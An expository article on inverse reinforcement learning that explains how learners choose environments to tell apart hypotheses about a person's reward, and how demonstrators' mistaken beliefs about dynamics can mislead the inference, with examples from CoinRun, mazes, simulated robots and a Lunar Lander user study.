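# Human Demonstrator Error in Environments Designed to Reveal Rewards

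## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to infer what someone wants from what they do. A learner, usually a computer program, observes the behavior of a person, called the demonstrator, and searches for a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action to represent what the person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward and a machine learns behavior that collects as much of it as possible. IRL is called "inverse" because it starts with the behavior and infers the reward.

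Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behavior to 1964, when Kalman asked whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behavior. Economists took up similar problems in the 1970s to infer preferences from choices, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the first machine learning methods. These methods are useful because many tasks, such as scrambling an egg well, are easier to show than to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in which Google Maps learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

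Behavior in one fixed setting often fits several rewards equally well. A learner can then ask for demonstrations in a designed environment, which it has chosen or altered so that those rewards would lead to different behavior. This works only if the learner can predict how a person with a given reward would act there, but the person has often never seen the designed environment before.

### The decision problem

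Methods for inferring a reward usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which describes a world where someone acts step by step. One example is CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles, some of them moving, and collects a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward.

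A state s is everything that matters about the present moment, which here means the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin. An action a is something the player can do, such as jumping. The dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s,a) gives the player's numerical reward for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a coin worth 10 that is twenty steps away is worth about 1.2 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

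A policy π(a|s) is a way of behaving, the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward a person can expect from there onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the same expectation for someone who takes action a first:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Action values link what a person wants to what they do, and they depend on both the reward and the dynamics. Someone may refuse to jump for a coin because they do not care about it, or because they think the jump will kill them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward R from the states, the actions, the dynamics and some observed behavior.

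### From choices to a belief about the reward

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behavior was optimal and looked for rewards that would make it optimal. They found that a large set of rewards fit, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. The assumption of optimality also fails easily with people, because a single mistake would permanently rule out the true reward.

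Most later work assumes that people choose better actions more often, without always choosing the best. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)), summed over all available actions b,

or, for short, P(a|s,R) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)). The number β is the rationality coefficient. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, describe its two ends: at β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β goes to infinity all the probability falls on the best actions. They also found that a learner does more harm by setting β too high than by setting it too low.

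Economists arrived at the same formula but interpret it differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, economic models treat the person as choosing optimally based on things the observer cannot see, so the choices look random only because the observer lacks that information. IRL researchers usually interpret the randomness as noise in the person's choices. The difference matters when an action looks odd, because under the economic interpretation it may not be a mistake.

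Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this model of choice into a method of inference. The learner starts with a prior P(R), its belief about the reward before seeing anything. It might assume, for instance, that most states carry almost no reward and a few carry a lot. After observing a set D of states and actions, it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(R|D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × …

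Inference raises the probability of rewards under which the observed actions were likely and lowers that of the others. The result is a distribution over rewards, which suits the problem because demonstrations seldom identify a single reward. The same update can combine demonstrations from several environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) multiplies the likelihoods from each environment together, computing the action values separately under each environment's dynamics.

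Ramachandran and Amir state that their update assumes the demonstrator is trying to maximize total reward, not exploring to find out how things work, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. The fixed policy allows the learner to multiply the probabilities of the choices as if each were a separate piece of evidence. Both conditions are easy to accept for an expert in a familiar job, but a person in an unfamiliar level may well spend the first minute trying out the buttons and then get better.

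### Two rewards, one path

In the standard CoinRun level, the coin is always at the right-hand end. A player who goes there might want the coin, or might want to reach the right end and not care about coins. *CoinRun* (2023) writes these two hypotheses as reward functions. R gives 1 when the player first gets the coin, and R′ gives 1 when the player first reaches the right end. As long as the coin is at the right end, both functions give their reward at the same moment on every path. Each action therefore has the same value under both, and so every demonstration is equally likely under both. However many demonstrations the learner sees on this level, they give it no evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

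Now suppose the coin is on the left and the player starts in the middle. Suppose also that going left is worth 3 more than going right to a coin-seeker, and 3 less to an end-seeker. With β = 1, the coin-seeker goes left with probability e³/(1 + e³), about 95%, and the end-seeker with probability 1/(1 + e³), about 5%. The coin-seeker is therefore e³, or about 20, times as likely to go left. If the learner initially considered both hypotheses equally likely, seeing one step left makes the odds about 20 to 1 in favor of the coin. A second, independent choice of the same kind raises the odds to about 400 to 1.

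In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that this ambiguity caused trouble in practice for programs they trained to play the game. The programs learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, receiving the coin's reward directly, with no human demonstrator. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to the ambiguity in IRL, since the training levels gave no way to tell whether the goal was the coin or the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the programs generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for a program to cope with coins placed anywhere.

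Even when the coin is moved, a demonstration tells the two rewards apart only where the coin lies off the path to the right, so the choice of environment needs some care. In the *CoinRun* experiments, a program trained with the coin at the end still picked up 59.13% of randomly placed coins, against 55.50% for a baseline program. It did not seek the coin out and would run past it, but many coins lay on its way.

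In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a person walks through a maze with three goal squares and some lava squares, always heading for the nearest goal. In a fixed maze, the person visits the same goal every time, so the learner never locates the other two. After three mazes, each chosen based on what the earlier ones had revealed, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava.

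### What a second environment can settle

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards a single environment leaves open. They grant the learner ideal data. It knows the dynamics, the discount factor and β, and it has watched for so long that it knows the exact probability of every action in every state. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann-rational formula, with values that allow for the same randomness at later steps. Even then, one can pick any function v that assigns a number to each state, and there is a reward that produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

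R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

One number per state therefore remains undetermined. In a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy places 300 independent constraints on them, so 100 remain undetermined however long the learner watches.

On each move, the terms in v subtract the discounted v of the next state from the person's reward, then add it back when the person leaves that state. Over a whole run these terms cancel on average, except for the v of the starting state, which no action can change. A reward that includes them therefore looks quite different from the true one but leads to the same behavior.

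A false reward can produce the same behavior as the true one if the amount it adds to R(s,a) is offset in the state that action a leads to. If the dynamics change and the action leads somewhere else, the two amounts may no longer cancel, and the false reward then predicts different behavior from the true one. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in two environments determines the reward up to a constant when the environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that no such adjustment can go undetected in both, except one that treats every state alike. The constant cannot be determined because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice in a problem that never ends. Changing the discount factor can also help identify the reward, but a learner can hardly change how patient a person is.

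This result has two conditions. The learner must know β to recover the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behavior the same. The reward must also depend only on the state and the action. For rewards that may also depend on the next state, Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and others that potential-based shaping leaves optimal behavior unchanged under all dynamics.

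Checking from the definition whether two environments are value-distinguishing is awkward, so *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test. One stacks the transition probabilities of both environments, weighted by their discount factors, into a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. For |S| states, the reward is fixed up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. In an experiment with randomly generated dynamics and 18 states, all 100 trials reached the required rank of 35. The test was also passed by two versions of a simple 100-square grid, in which moves went astray with weight 0.4 and 0.2 respectively.

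Passing the test is a minimum requirement. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors when the learner has only an estimate of the dynamics, and Cao and colleagues make a similar point about errors in the estimated policy. Two environments that barely differ may identify the reward in theory, but a learner with a handful of demonstrations may learn little more from both than from one.

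In some problems, demonstrations cannot fully determine the reward, however many environments are used. Rolland and colleagues prove this for worlds that contain a variable the person cannot influence, such as wind direction. An observer cannot infer how much someone likes a north wind from their actions, because nothing they do can bring one about. For many purposes, the reward need not be fully determined. In a windy grid world, demonstrations under four different wind distributions left the reward undetermined, but a reward learned from them still produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Restricting the form of the reward also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the reward could not be recovered in general, but it could be recovered exactly when it was known to be a weighted sum of three given quantities.

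One environment can also be strictly more informative than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an environment's layout determines which paths are possible, and therefore which rewards a learner can tell apart. In its two-environment example, a reward learned in the first environment works in both, while one learned only in the second can fail in the first. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note a simpler source of ambiguity, which is that demonstrations provide no information about the reward in states that the dynamics make unreachable. Both findings favor collecting demonstrations in states the demonstrator has not yet visited.

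### The assumption about the person

The identifiability proofs assume that the demonstrator follows an idealized rule of choice in every environment, including the new ones. Villin and colleagues assume an optimal expert whose level of randomness the learner knows. When they extend their result to imperfect experts, they add an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow the idealized model, and leave open whether a more flexible version would describe them better. The learner's human model is its assumption about how a person with a given reward would behave, and every inference above depends on it.

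Suppose the player in the altered CoinRun level wants the coin but wrongly believes that the ledge on the left is deadly, and so goes right. A learner that assumes the player's beliefs are correct will then favor the wrong reward by 20 to 1. If the player makes the same mistake in three such levels, the odds pass 8,000 to 1, so additional demonstrations strengthen the error. In the standard level, the same false belief would not have misled the learner, because both hypotheses predicted the same path.

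The inference depends on the person behaving in the new environment as the human model predicts. It can fail when people misjudge how the environment works, plan only a few steps ahead, act in order to teach, struggle with the controls, or make more mistakes than usual.

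## How environments are chosen to separate reward hypotheses

A learner that can choose where to watch someone needs a rule for choosing. Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed one that works in rounds. The learner starts with a set of possible environments, such as all the mazes it can make by placing obstacles on a grid. It also has a fixed number of rounds, because a person's time is expensive. In each round, the learner does the following:

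1. It draws sample reward functions from its current belief.
2. It finds the environment where its uncertainty about the reward would cost the most.
3. It watches the person act there.
4. It updates the belief using the demonstrations from every round so far.

### The cost of not knowing the reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure the cost in the second step as regret, which is the reward a policy misses by not being the best one. For a reward function R and an environment with dynamics T, the regret of a policy π is

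ℓ(R,T,π) = V\*(R,T) − V(R,T,π),

where V\* is the most reward anyone could expect to collect there and V is what π would collect. The learner does not know R, so it averages the regret over its belief P. This average is the Bayesian regret:

BR(T,π) = E[ℓ(R,T,π)], with R drawn from P.

The learner then picks the environment that solves

max over T of min over π of BR(T,π).

In the maximin Bayesian regret rule, the inner minimum gives the best compromise policy for each environment, which is the one that loses least on average across the rewards the learner still considers plausible. The outer maximum selects the environment where this policy loses the most. Because a policy's value in a given environment is a weighted sum of rewards, the best compromise is the optimal policy for the average reward under the learner's belief.

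Suppose the learner gives a probability of one half to each of the two CoinRun hypotheses, that the player wants the coin or wants to reach the right-hand end. In the standard level, running right is best under both, so the regret is zero. In another level, the coin is on the left, there is time to go only one way, and the wrong choice loses 3 points. The learner's policy has an even chance of being wrong whichever way it goes, so the smallest achievable regret is 1.5, and the learner chooses this level over the standard one. If the player goes left and β = 1, the probability that they want the coin rises to about 95%. The regret of a similar level then falls to about 0.14, and the learner will probably use its next round to test a different uncertainty.

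A learner could instead choose environments that reduce its uncertainty about the reward, usually measured by entropy, which is higher when a belief is more spread out. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that some uncertainty does not matter. Suppose the learner cannot tell whether a square at the end of a blind corridor is worth −1 or −2. No good route goes there in either case, so finding out would lower the entropy without improving any route. Such uncertainty does not add to regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if the maximin regret reaches zero, optimizing the average reward under the belief gives an optimal policy in every environment in the set. That reward may still differ from the true one in ways that do not affect the best behavior in those environments.

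### Results in mazes

ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian IRL) applies the rule to small problems where the learner can sample directly from its belief. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it on the maze with three goals. Goal squares were worth 1 and lava squares −1, and the discount factor was 0.9. The learner could move obstacles but not goals or lava. It chose three mazes and received two demonstrations in each.

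ED-BIRL located all three goals, but a learner kept to one maze did not. Another learner, which used random mazes where each square had an obstacle with probability 0.3, also missed some goals. One of its mazes walled the demonstrator in, so that demonstration gave no information. In a second version of the task, the researchers ruled out such mazes and allowed eight rounds, but the learner using random mazes still missed some goals because the top right one was always the best to visit.

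The maze results come from a few illustrated runs, so they are more useful for explaining the method than for measuring its benefit. Another test used five randomly generated problems, each with 50 states and 500 test environments. On average, the rewards that ED-BIRL learned led to smaller losses than rewards learned from random environments or from a single environment.

### Results in simulated control tasks

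Computing a full belief over rewards takes too much computation in larger problems, so Kleine Buening and colleagues built ED-AIRL on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which learns a reward while training a program to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's. AIRL produces one reward estimate instead of a belief, so ED-AIRL fits a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and treats these rewards as equally likely hypotheses. It also fits one joint reward to all the demonstrations, then chooses the environment where acting on the joint reward would lose the most reward according to the separate estimates.

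They tested it on a continuous maze, in which an agent collects targets, and on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They varied the maze by adding walls, and the robots by changing gravity and body features. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, and every method received 50 demonstrations. The table shows the average score in the test environments with its standard error, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

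| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL, chosen environments | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| RIME, imitation from random environments | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 |
| GAIL, imitation from one environment | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 |
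| Behavioral cloning, one environment | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

ED-AIRL beat single-environment AIRL on every task, but its advantage over random environments is less certain. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did at least as well, so the gain there came from using several environments, not from choosing them. In the maze task, random environments added almost nothing to AIRL, while chosen ones added 19 points. This is partly because some mazes were useless. In one, the researchers had disabled the agent's movement, and ED-AIRL avoided that maze in all five runs.

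Swimmer is the one environment where learning rewards had little advantage over imitation. Behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state, scored 130, and GAIL, another imitation method, scored 110. The copied policies kept working when gravity and the body changed. If the right behavior hardly depends on the environment, a learner gains little by working out the reward.

No people took part in these experiments. According to the appendix, the maze expert was a program following a Boltzmann-rational policy, the same model the learner used to interpret it. In the control tasks, the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning for equal time in the original and altered environments, so they had practiced under the changed gravity before demonstrating in it. A person would arrive with habits from normal gravity, and the scores don't show how much those habits would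 matter. Sobti, Shome and Kavraki did test designed environments with human participants.

### Other things a person can supply

Kleine Buening and colleagues ask the person for a few demonstrations in each environment. Other methods that use several environments require something different from the person, which affects the mistakes the person can make.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and a known part specific to the task, such as parking the car. In each task, the person supplies their optimal behavior in full, as the share of time they would spend in each state.

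Amin and colleagues show that a learner free to choose the tasks can find the hidden part of the reward by binary search. In every state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero, and the learner adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, their own reward plus the bonus must be at least zero. If they leave, the sum must be at most zero. Each new bonus halves the range of possible rewards, so ten tasks narrow a reward between −1 and 1 to a range about 0.002 wide. The search covers all states at once.

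The efficiency depends on the person never making a mistake. Each halving of the range moves the next question closer to the person's point of indifference, so in later tasks the person must choose between almost equal options. A Boltzmann-rational person would choose nearly at random between them unless β were very large. A single wrong answer would discard the half of the range that contains the true reward, and the search has no step for recovering it.

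Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner does not choose and that can arrive in any order. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε. With d unknown reward parameters, the number of demonstrations grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε). The person must therefore judge behavior as well as demonstrate it. Amin and colleagues argue that a flaw the person fails to notice should perhaps not count as a mistake.

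In the method of He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the person writes a reward function and revises it when it fails. The learner treats what they write as a proxy, a reward that works in the environments the designer has considered and may fail elsewhere. Its human model gives the probability that a designer whose true reward has weights w\* writes a proxy w̃:

P(w̃|w\*) ∝ exp(β × the total true reward of the behavior that w̃ produces in those environments).

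The learner then proposes the environment with the highest mutual information, which is the amount by which it expects the designer's next answer to reduce the entropy of its belief.

He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features that made up the reward. Rewards designed with the proposed environments caused fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed with random or difficult-looking environments. The useful environments did not always look hard. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

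This is evidence that choosing environments can help real people express what they want. It is weaker evidence about demonstrations, because the experts never drove. A planning program turned their weights into driving, and they watched the result. This ruled out errors from poor steering or failing to plan far enough ahead, though the experts could still misjudge a weight.

*CRED* (2026) requires even less of the person. The learner picks an environment, generates two paths through it, and asks the person which they prefer. The person does not have to find a good path, but they still need to understand what they are comparing.

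### A newer rule based on information

Villin and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind ED-BIRL, return to demonstrations and replace regret with a measure of information. For each environment they compute a matrix H, which describes how much the expert's behavior there would change if the reward changed slightly. A reward change that leaves behavior the same contributes nothing to H. They add up the matrices of the environments already used and choose the one that adds most to the total. If the reward had a single unknown number, the score would be

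log(1 + h/H₀),

where h is the information a new demonstration would bring and H₀ is what the learner already has. An environment scores highly when it reveals something that the earlier ones left uncertain.

The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of it. After this warm-up, the largest loss in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues had no such guarantee. In practice the warm-up was often unnecessary. With 100 random mazes to choose from, the method without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100.

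Villin and colleagues also compared it with the 2024 method on 1,000 environments that neither method had used. When some environments were much more distinctive than others, the worst loss was 0.126 for the new method without warm-up, 0.165 for the older method and 0.196 for using the environments in turn. When the environments were about equally different from each other, the losses were 0.029, 0.033 and 0.032, in the same order. Choosing environments carefully therefore helps mainly when a few reveal much more than the rest. The expert was again a program that behaved according to the learner's model of humans.

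Villin and colleagues report that AMBER, a 2024 algorithm by Nitschke and others, chooses environments that maximize the entropy of behavior, and that a method by Bajgar and others chooses environments that maximize expected information gain.

### Two uses of the human model

In these methods, the learner relies on the same assumption about the person first to predict which environment will be informative, and then to interpret what the person does there.

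The second use is explicit in ED-BIRL, which updates its belief with the Boltzmann-rational formula. The first use is less obvious because the regret formula contains no model of the person. Regret is high where the plausible rewards require different behavior, but such an environment is informative only if the person's behavior follows from their reward in roughly the way the learner expects. Villin and colleagues build this assumption into H, which they compute for an expert with a known level of randomness.

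The two uses can involve different models. He and Dragan's learner allows for an imperfect designer when it interprets a proxy reward, but when it predicts how informative an environment will be, it assumes that the designer will write down the true reward exactly. This shortcut made the calculation manageable and worked well in their tests.

A learner's mistake about the person can therefore affect both which environment it chooses and what it infers from the person's behavior. Suppose every player shares the false belief about the deadly ledge in the altered CoinRun level. They will all go right whatever they want, so the level reveals nothing about their reward. The learner rates the level as highly informative, chooses it, and then treats the step to the right as evidence that the player doesn't want the coin.

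The false conclusion also affects which level the learner chooses next. The learner is now about 95% sure that the player wants the right-hand end, so the regret of another level that tests the same question has fallen from 1.5 to 0.14. A level that tests a different question and has a regret of 0.5 now looks more useful, so the learner may never try a level with the coin on the left and no ledge, which would have exposed the error. For the same reason, a regret near zero is reassuring only if the learner still gives the true reward a reasonable probability.

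Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that ED-BIRL could also estimate β from the demonstrations. This would help with a person who is more erratic than expected. It would not identify the false belief about the ledge, because β describes how random the choices are and these players all make the same choice.

Villin and colleagues analyze in detail one kind of mismatch, where the expert's behavior in every environment fits a single reward close to the true one. This covers a person who is slightly wrong about the goal, or whose randomness differs from what the learner assumes. The learned reward then works about as well as the expert does, and more demonstrations do not remove the remaining loss. For a mismatch in randomness, their bound on this loss grows with the square of the relative error, so an error of 50% allows 25 times as much loss as one of 10%. The analysis does not cover a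 person who misjudges only the unfamiliar environments, because their behavior there would fit a different reward from their behavior elsewhere.

### Solvable, but not necessarily familiar

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the environments their rule selects are generally solvable for the expert. If walls block every goal, all policies collect about the same reward, so regret is close to zero and the learner chooses a different environment. The rule therefore helps avoid wasting a person's time on unsolvable mazes, which random generation can produce.

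This protection comes from using regret, and not every measure of information provides it. Villin and colleagues' rule often selected unsolvable mazes. When all the goals were out of reach but the rest of the maze was open, their simulated expert wandered at random. The learner could infer that all the reachable squares were worth the same. A real person might instead search along the walls for a gap, or give up and stand still. A learner that expected random wandering would then conclude that the person liked the walls, or the square where they stopped.

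The argument shows only that some policy does well in a solvable environment. The regret formula computes the best value V\* using the correct dynamics and perfect planning, and it doesn't account for how familiar or easy to understand the environment is. Two mazes with the same regret therefore rank equally under the rule, even if one is an ordinary corridor and the other requires a long detour through one-way doors.

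Whoever builds the set of environments can leave out the strange ones, or the learner can choose more familiar environments that reveal less about the reward. Both are harder when the strangeness is hidden, as with a robot in altered gravity, which looks the same as before until someone tries to move it.

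## Wrong beliefs about how the environment works

People choose actions based on what they expect those actions to do. A demonstrator's internal dynamics model is their belief about the environment's dynamics, and it may be wrong, as with the CoinRun player who thinks a harmless ledge is deadly. A plan that makes sense under that belief can still look odd to a learner that uses the true dynamics.

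Suppose a person believes the dynamics are T̂ when they are really T. Their action values then follow the usual formula with T̂ in place of T. If they avoid an action because they wrongly expect it to lead somewhere bad, a learner that uses T can only explain this by changing its estimate of the reward.

Model-free methods, including the AIRL method used in ED-AIRL, don't explicitly model the environment's dynamics. They learn from the states that actually followed the person's actions. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume the person's beliefs are correct.

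### A detour that looks like a dislike

Suppose a person can reach a goal by a shortcut over blue tiles, with a reward of −2, or by a detour, with a reward of −6. The learner considers two hypotheses about the reward. Under A, the tiles don't affect it, and under B, the person dislikes the tiles enough that crossing them lowers it by another 10. A is true, but the person takes the detour because they wrongly expect to slip on the tiles, which would also lower the reward by 10. The table shows how likely the detour is in each case when β = 1.

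| Reward | Person's belief | Value of shortcut | Value of detour | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tiles harmless | correct | −2 | −6 | 1.8% |
| B: tiles disliked | correct | −12 | −6 | 99.8% |
| A: tiles harmless | expects a slip | −12 | −6 | 99.8% |
| B: tiles disliked | expects a slip | −22 | −6 | almost 100% |

A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct compares the top two rows. The detour is about 55 times as likely under B, so one demonstration moves the learner from even odds to about 55 to 1 in favor of the wrong hypothesis. After three such demonstrations, the odds are about 170,000 to 1. A person who fears a slip but doesn't dislike the tiles behaves exactly like one who dislikes the tiles but expects no slip, so the learner can't detect its error from the demonstrations.

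A learner that accounts for the false belief compares the bottom two rows, and its odds stay at about 1 to 1. The person would have taken the detour whether or not they disliked the tiles, so the demonstration gives almost no evidence about the reward. Accounting for the belief prevents the wrong conclusion, but the learner still needs another demonstration to find out which hypothesis is true.

The learner could get a useful demonstration by making the detour longer. If the detour costs 17, a person who expects a slip will cross the tiles under A, at an expected cost of 12, and avoid them under B, where crossing would cost 22. Each choice has a probability of about 99%. A learner that assumed the person's beliefs were correct would judge this environment uninformative, because it would predict that the person crosses the tiles under both hypotheses. The most informative environment therefore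 depends on the person's beliefs.

### False beliefs in real people

Psychologists have found that people's beliefs about motion are often wrong in the same way. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite a study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) of how people think objects move. People's judgments were closer to an old theory, in which a thrown object carries a force that keeps it going, than to Newton's laws. People also tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who ignores inertia would steer a heavy robot arm as if it stopped when they let go of the controls.

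People also misjudge systems that respond slowly. In experiments by Sterman (1989), participants managed simulated systems with delays, and ordered too much because they took too little account of orders they had placed but not yet received. An observer who took this behavior at face value might conclude that they wanted large stocks. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) found that even well-educated adults have trouble with simple accumulation. Shown a graph of how many people enter and leave a store each minute, many could not say when the most people were inside.

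Reddy and colleagues report that Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015) developed a way to infer students' misconceptions from their actions in settings such as educational games, and that related work used the inferred beliefs to give personalized hints. The 2015 method chooses from a fixed list of possible beliefs, so it can find only misconceptions that someone has thought to include.

Practice doesn't always correct false beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Rust, Anderson, Rosen and Wong estimated how professional tennis players believe serve direction affects their chance of winning the game, and argued that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. Rawat and Rust also cite laboratory experiments by Mu and others (2025), in which people made poor choices because their beliefs differed from what Bayes' rule implies.

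These studies make it plausible that demonstrators will misjudge a designed environment, particularly one with unusual physics or delays. They do not measure how much such mistakes would distort an inferred reward.

### Measuring beliefs on tasks with known rewards

The tennis researchers could estimate beliefs because they could reasonably assume they knew the reward, since a server wants to win the game. They also restricted the form the beliefs could take. A learner can use the same idea by giving a person calibration tasks, whose reward the learner knows. If the person acts oddly in these tasks, the learner can look for the cause in their beliefs.

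Reddy and colleagues developed a method for this called inverse soft Q-learning. For each calibration task i, the learner knows the reward Rᵢ and observes the person's actions. It then looks for a single internal dynamics model T̂ and a set of action values Qᵢ for each task that satisfy

Qᵢ(s,a) = Σ T̂(s′|s,a) [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)], with Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp(Qᵢ(s,b)),

where the first sum runs over next states s′ and the second over available actions b. "Soft" refers to the value Vᵢ, which allows for the person's randomness at later steps instead of assuming the best action every time. The person chooses according to the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1.

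The learner adjusts T̂ and the action values together to minimize

−Σ log P(a|s) + (ρ/2) × (the total squared error in the equation for Qᵢ).

The first term is small when the person's actions were likely. The second keeps the action values consistent with the believed dynamics, and the number ρ sets how strictly. The learner uses only the states and the actions the person chose in them. It leaves out the state that followed each action, which an ordinary method for learning dynamics would record, because that state may not be the one the person expected.

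A single task is usually not enough to infer what the person believes about the environment. Suppose the goal is five squares to the right and the person presses the left button. They may believe that this button moves them one square to the right, or that it takes them straight to the goal. If the learner also watches them in a task where the goal is only one square to the right, the two beliefs predict different choices. With only one task, the learner can explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead to the best state. Several tasks make such explanations harder to find, because the same beliefs must explain the person's behavior in all of them.

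Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects only results that some real action could produce. This assumption fits someone who has confused two buttons, but not someone who expects a button to do something impossible.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people. In a grid of 49 squares, each of which could be the goal, the simulated person had the buttons mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The person's beliefs were easier to learn when they made the same mistake in every square than when the mistake varied from square to square. In another test, based on the finding about inertia, a simulated person steered a moving point as if the keys set its velocity, when the keys actually set its acceleration. The method correctly found that this person expected no inertia.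 Both tests used 1,000 demonstrations per task, far more than a real person would give.

Reddy and colleagues also used the grid to test whether knowing a person's beliefs helps a learner infer an unknown reward. They first estimated a simulated person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then used those beliefs to interpret demonstrations with an unknown reward. The learner recovered accurate rewards, while a standard IRL method that assumed the person's beliefs were correct did not. This is direct evidence that correcting for false beliefs can work, but only for a simulated person who acted almost optimally on those beliefs, as the method assumes. Reddy and colleagues did not test reward recovery with real people.

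Calibration has two further requirements. First, the learner must know everything the person cares about in the calibration tasks. If a person dislikes blue tiles and the learner leaves this out of the reward it assumes, it will wrongly conclude that the person avoids the tiles because they expect to slip. Second, the person's beliefs must carry over to the environment where the reward is unknown. Reddy and colleagues changed the goal from task to task but kept the dynamics the same. A learner that designs environments may change the dynamics too. If the calibration mazes have no blue tiles, the learner cannot find out what the person believes about blue tiles by watching them in those mazes.

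### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested estimating beliefs with 12 people, who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. The reward included a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed and tilt.

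The participants learned the rules and practiced for 9 to 18 rounds. Each then played 45 rounds without assistance and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. Without assistance they crashed often, and they seemed to underestimate gravity.

To estimate what the players believed, the researchers generated 100 versions of the game's physics by varying seven settings, such as engine power and game speed, and looked for the versions that best explained the players' actions. Game speed mattered much more than the other settings, and the players' actions fit a slower game better than the real one. In a slower game, less simulated time passes at each step, so the forces have less effect and the craft moves more slowly.

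When a player pressed a button, the assistance program used this estimate to calculate where the craft would have gone next in the slower game. It then chose the real action that came closest to that result. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the table shows some of the average ratings.

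| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
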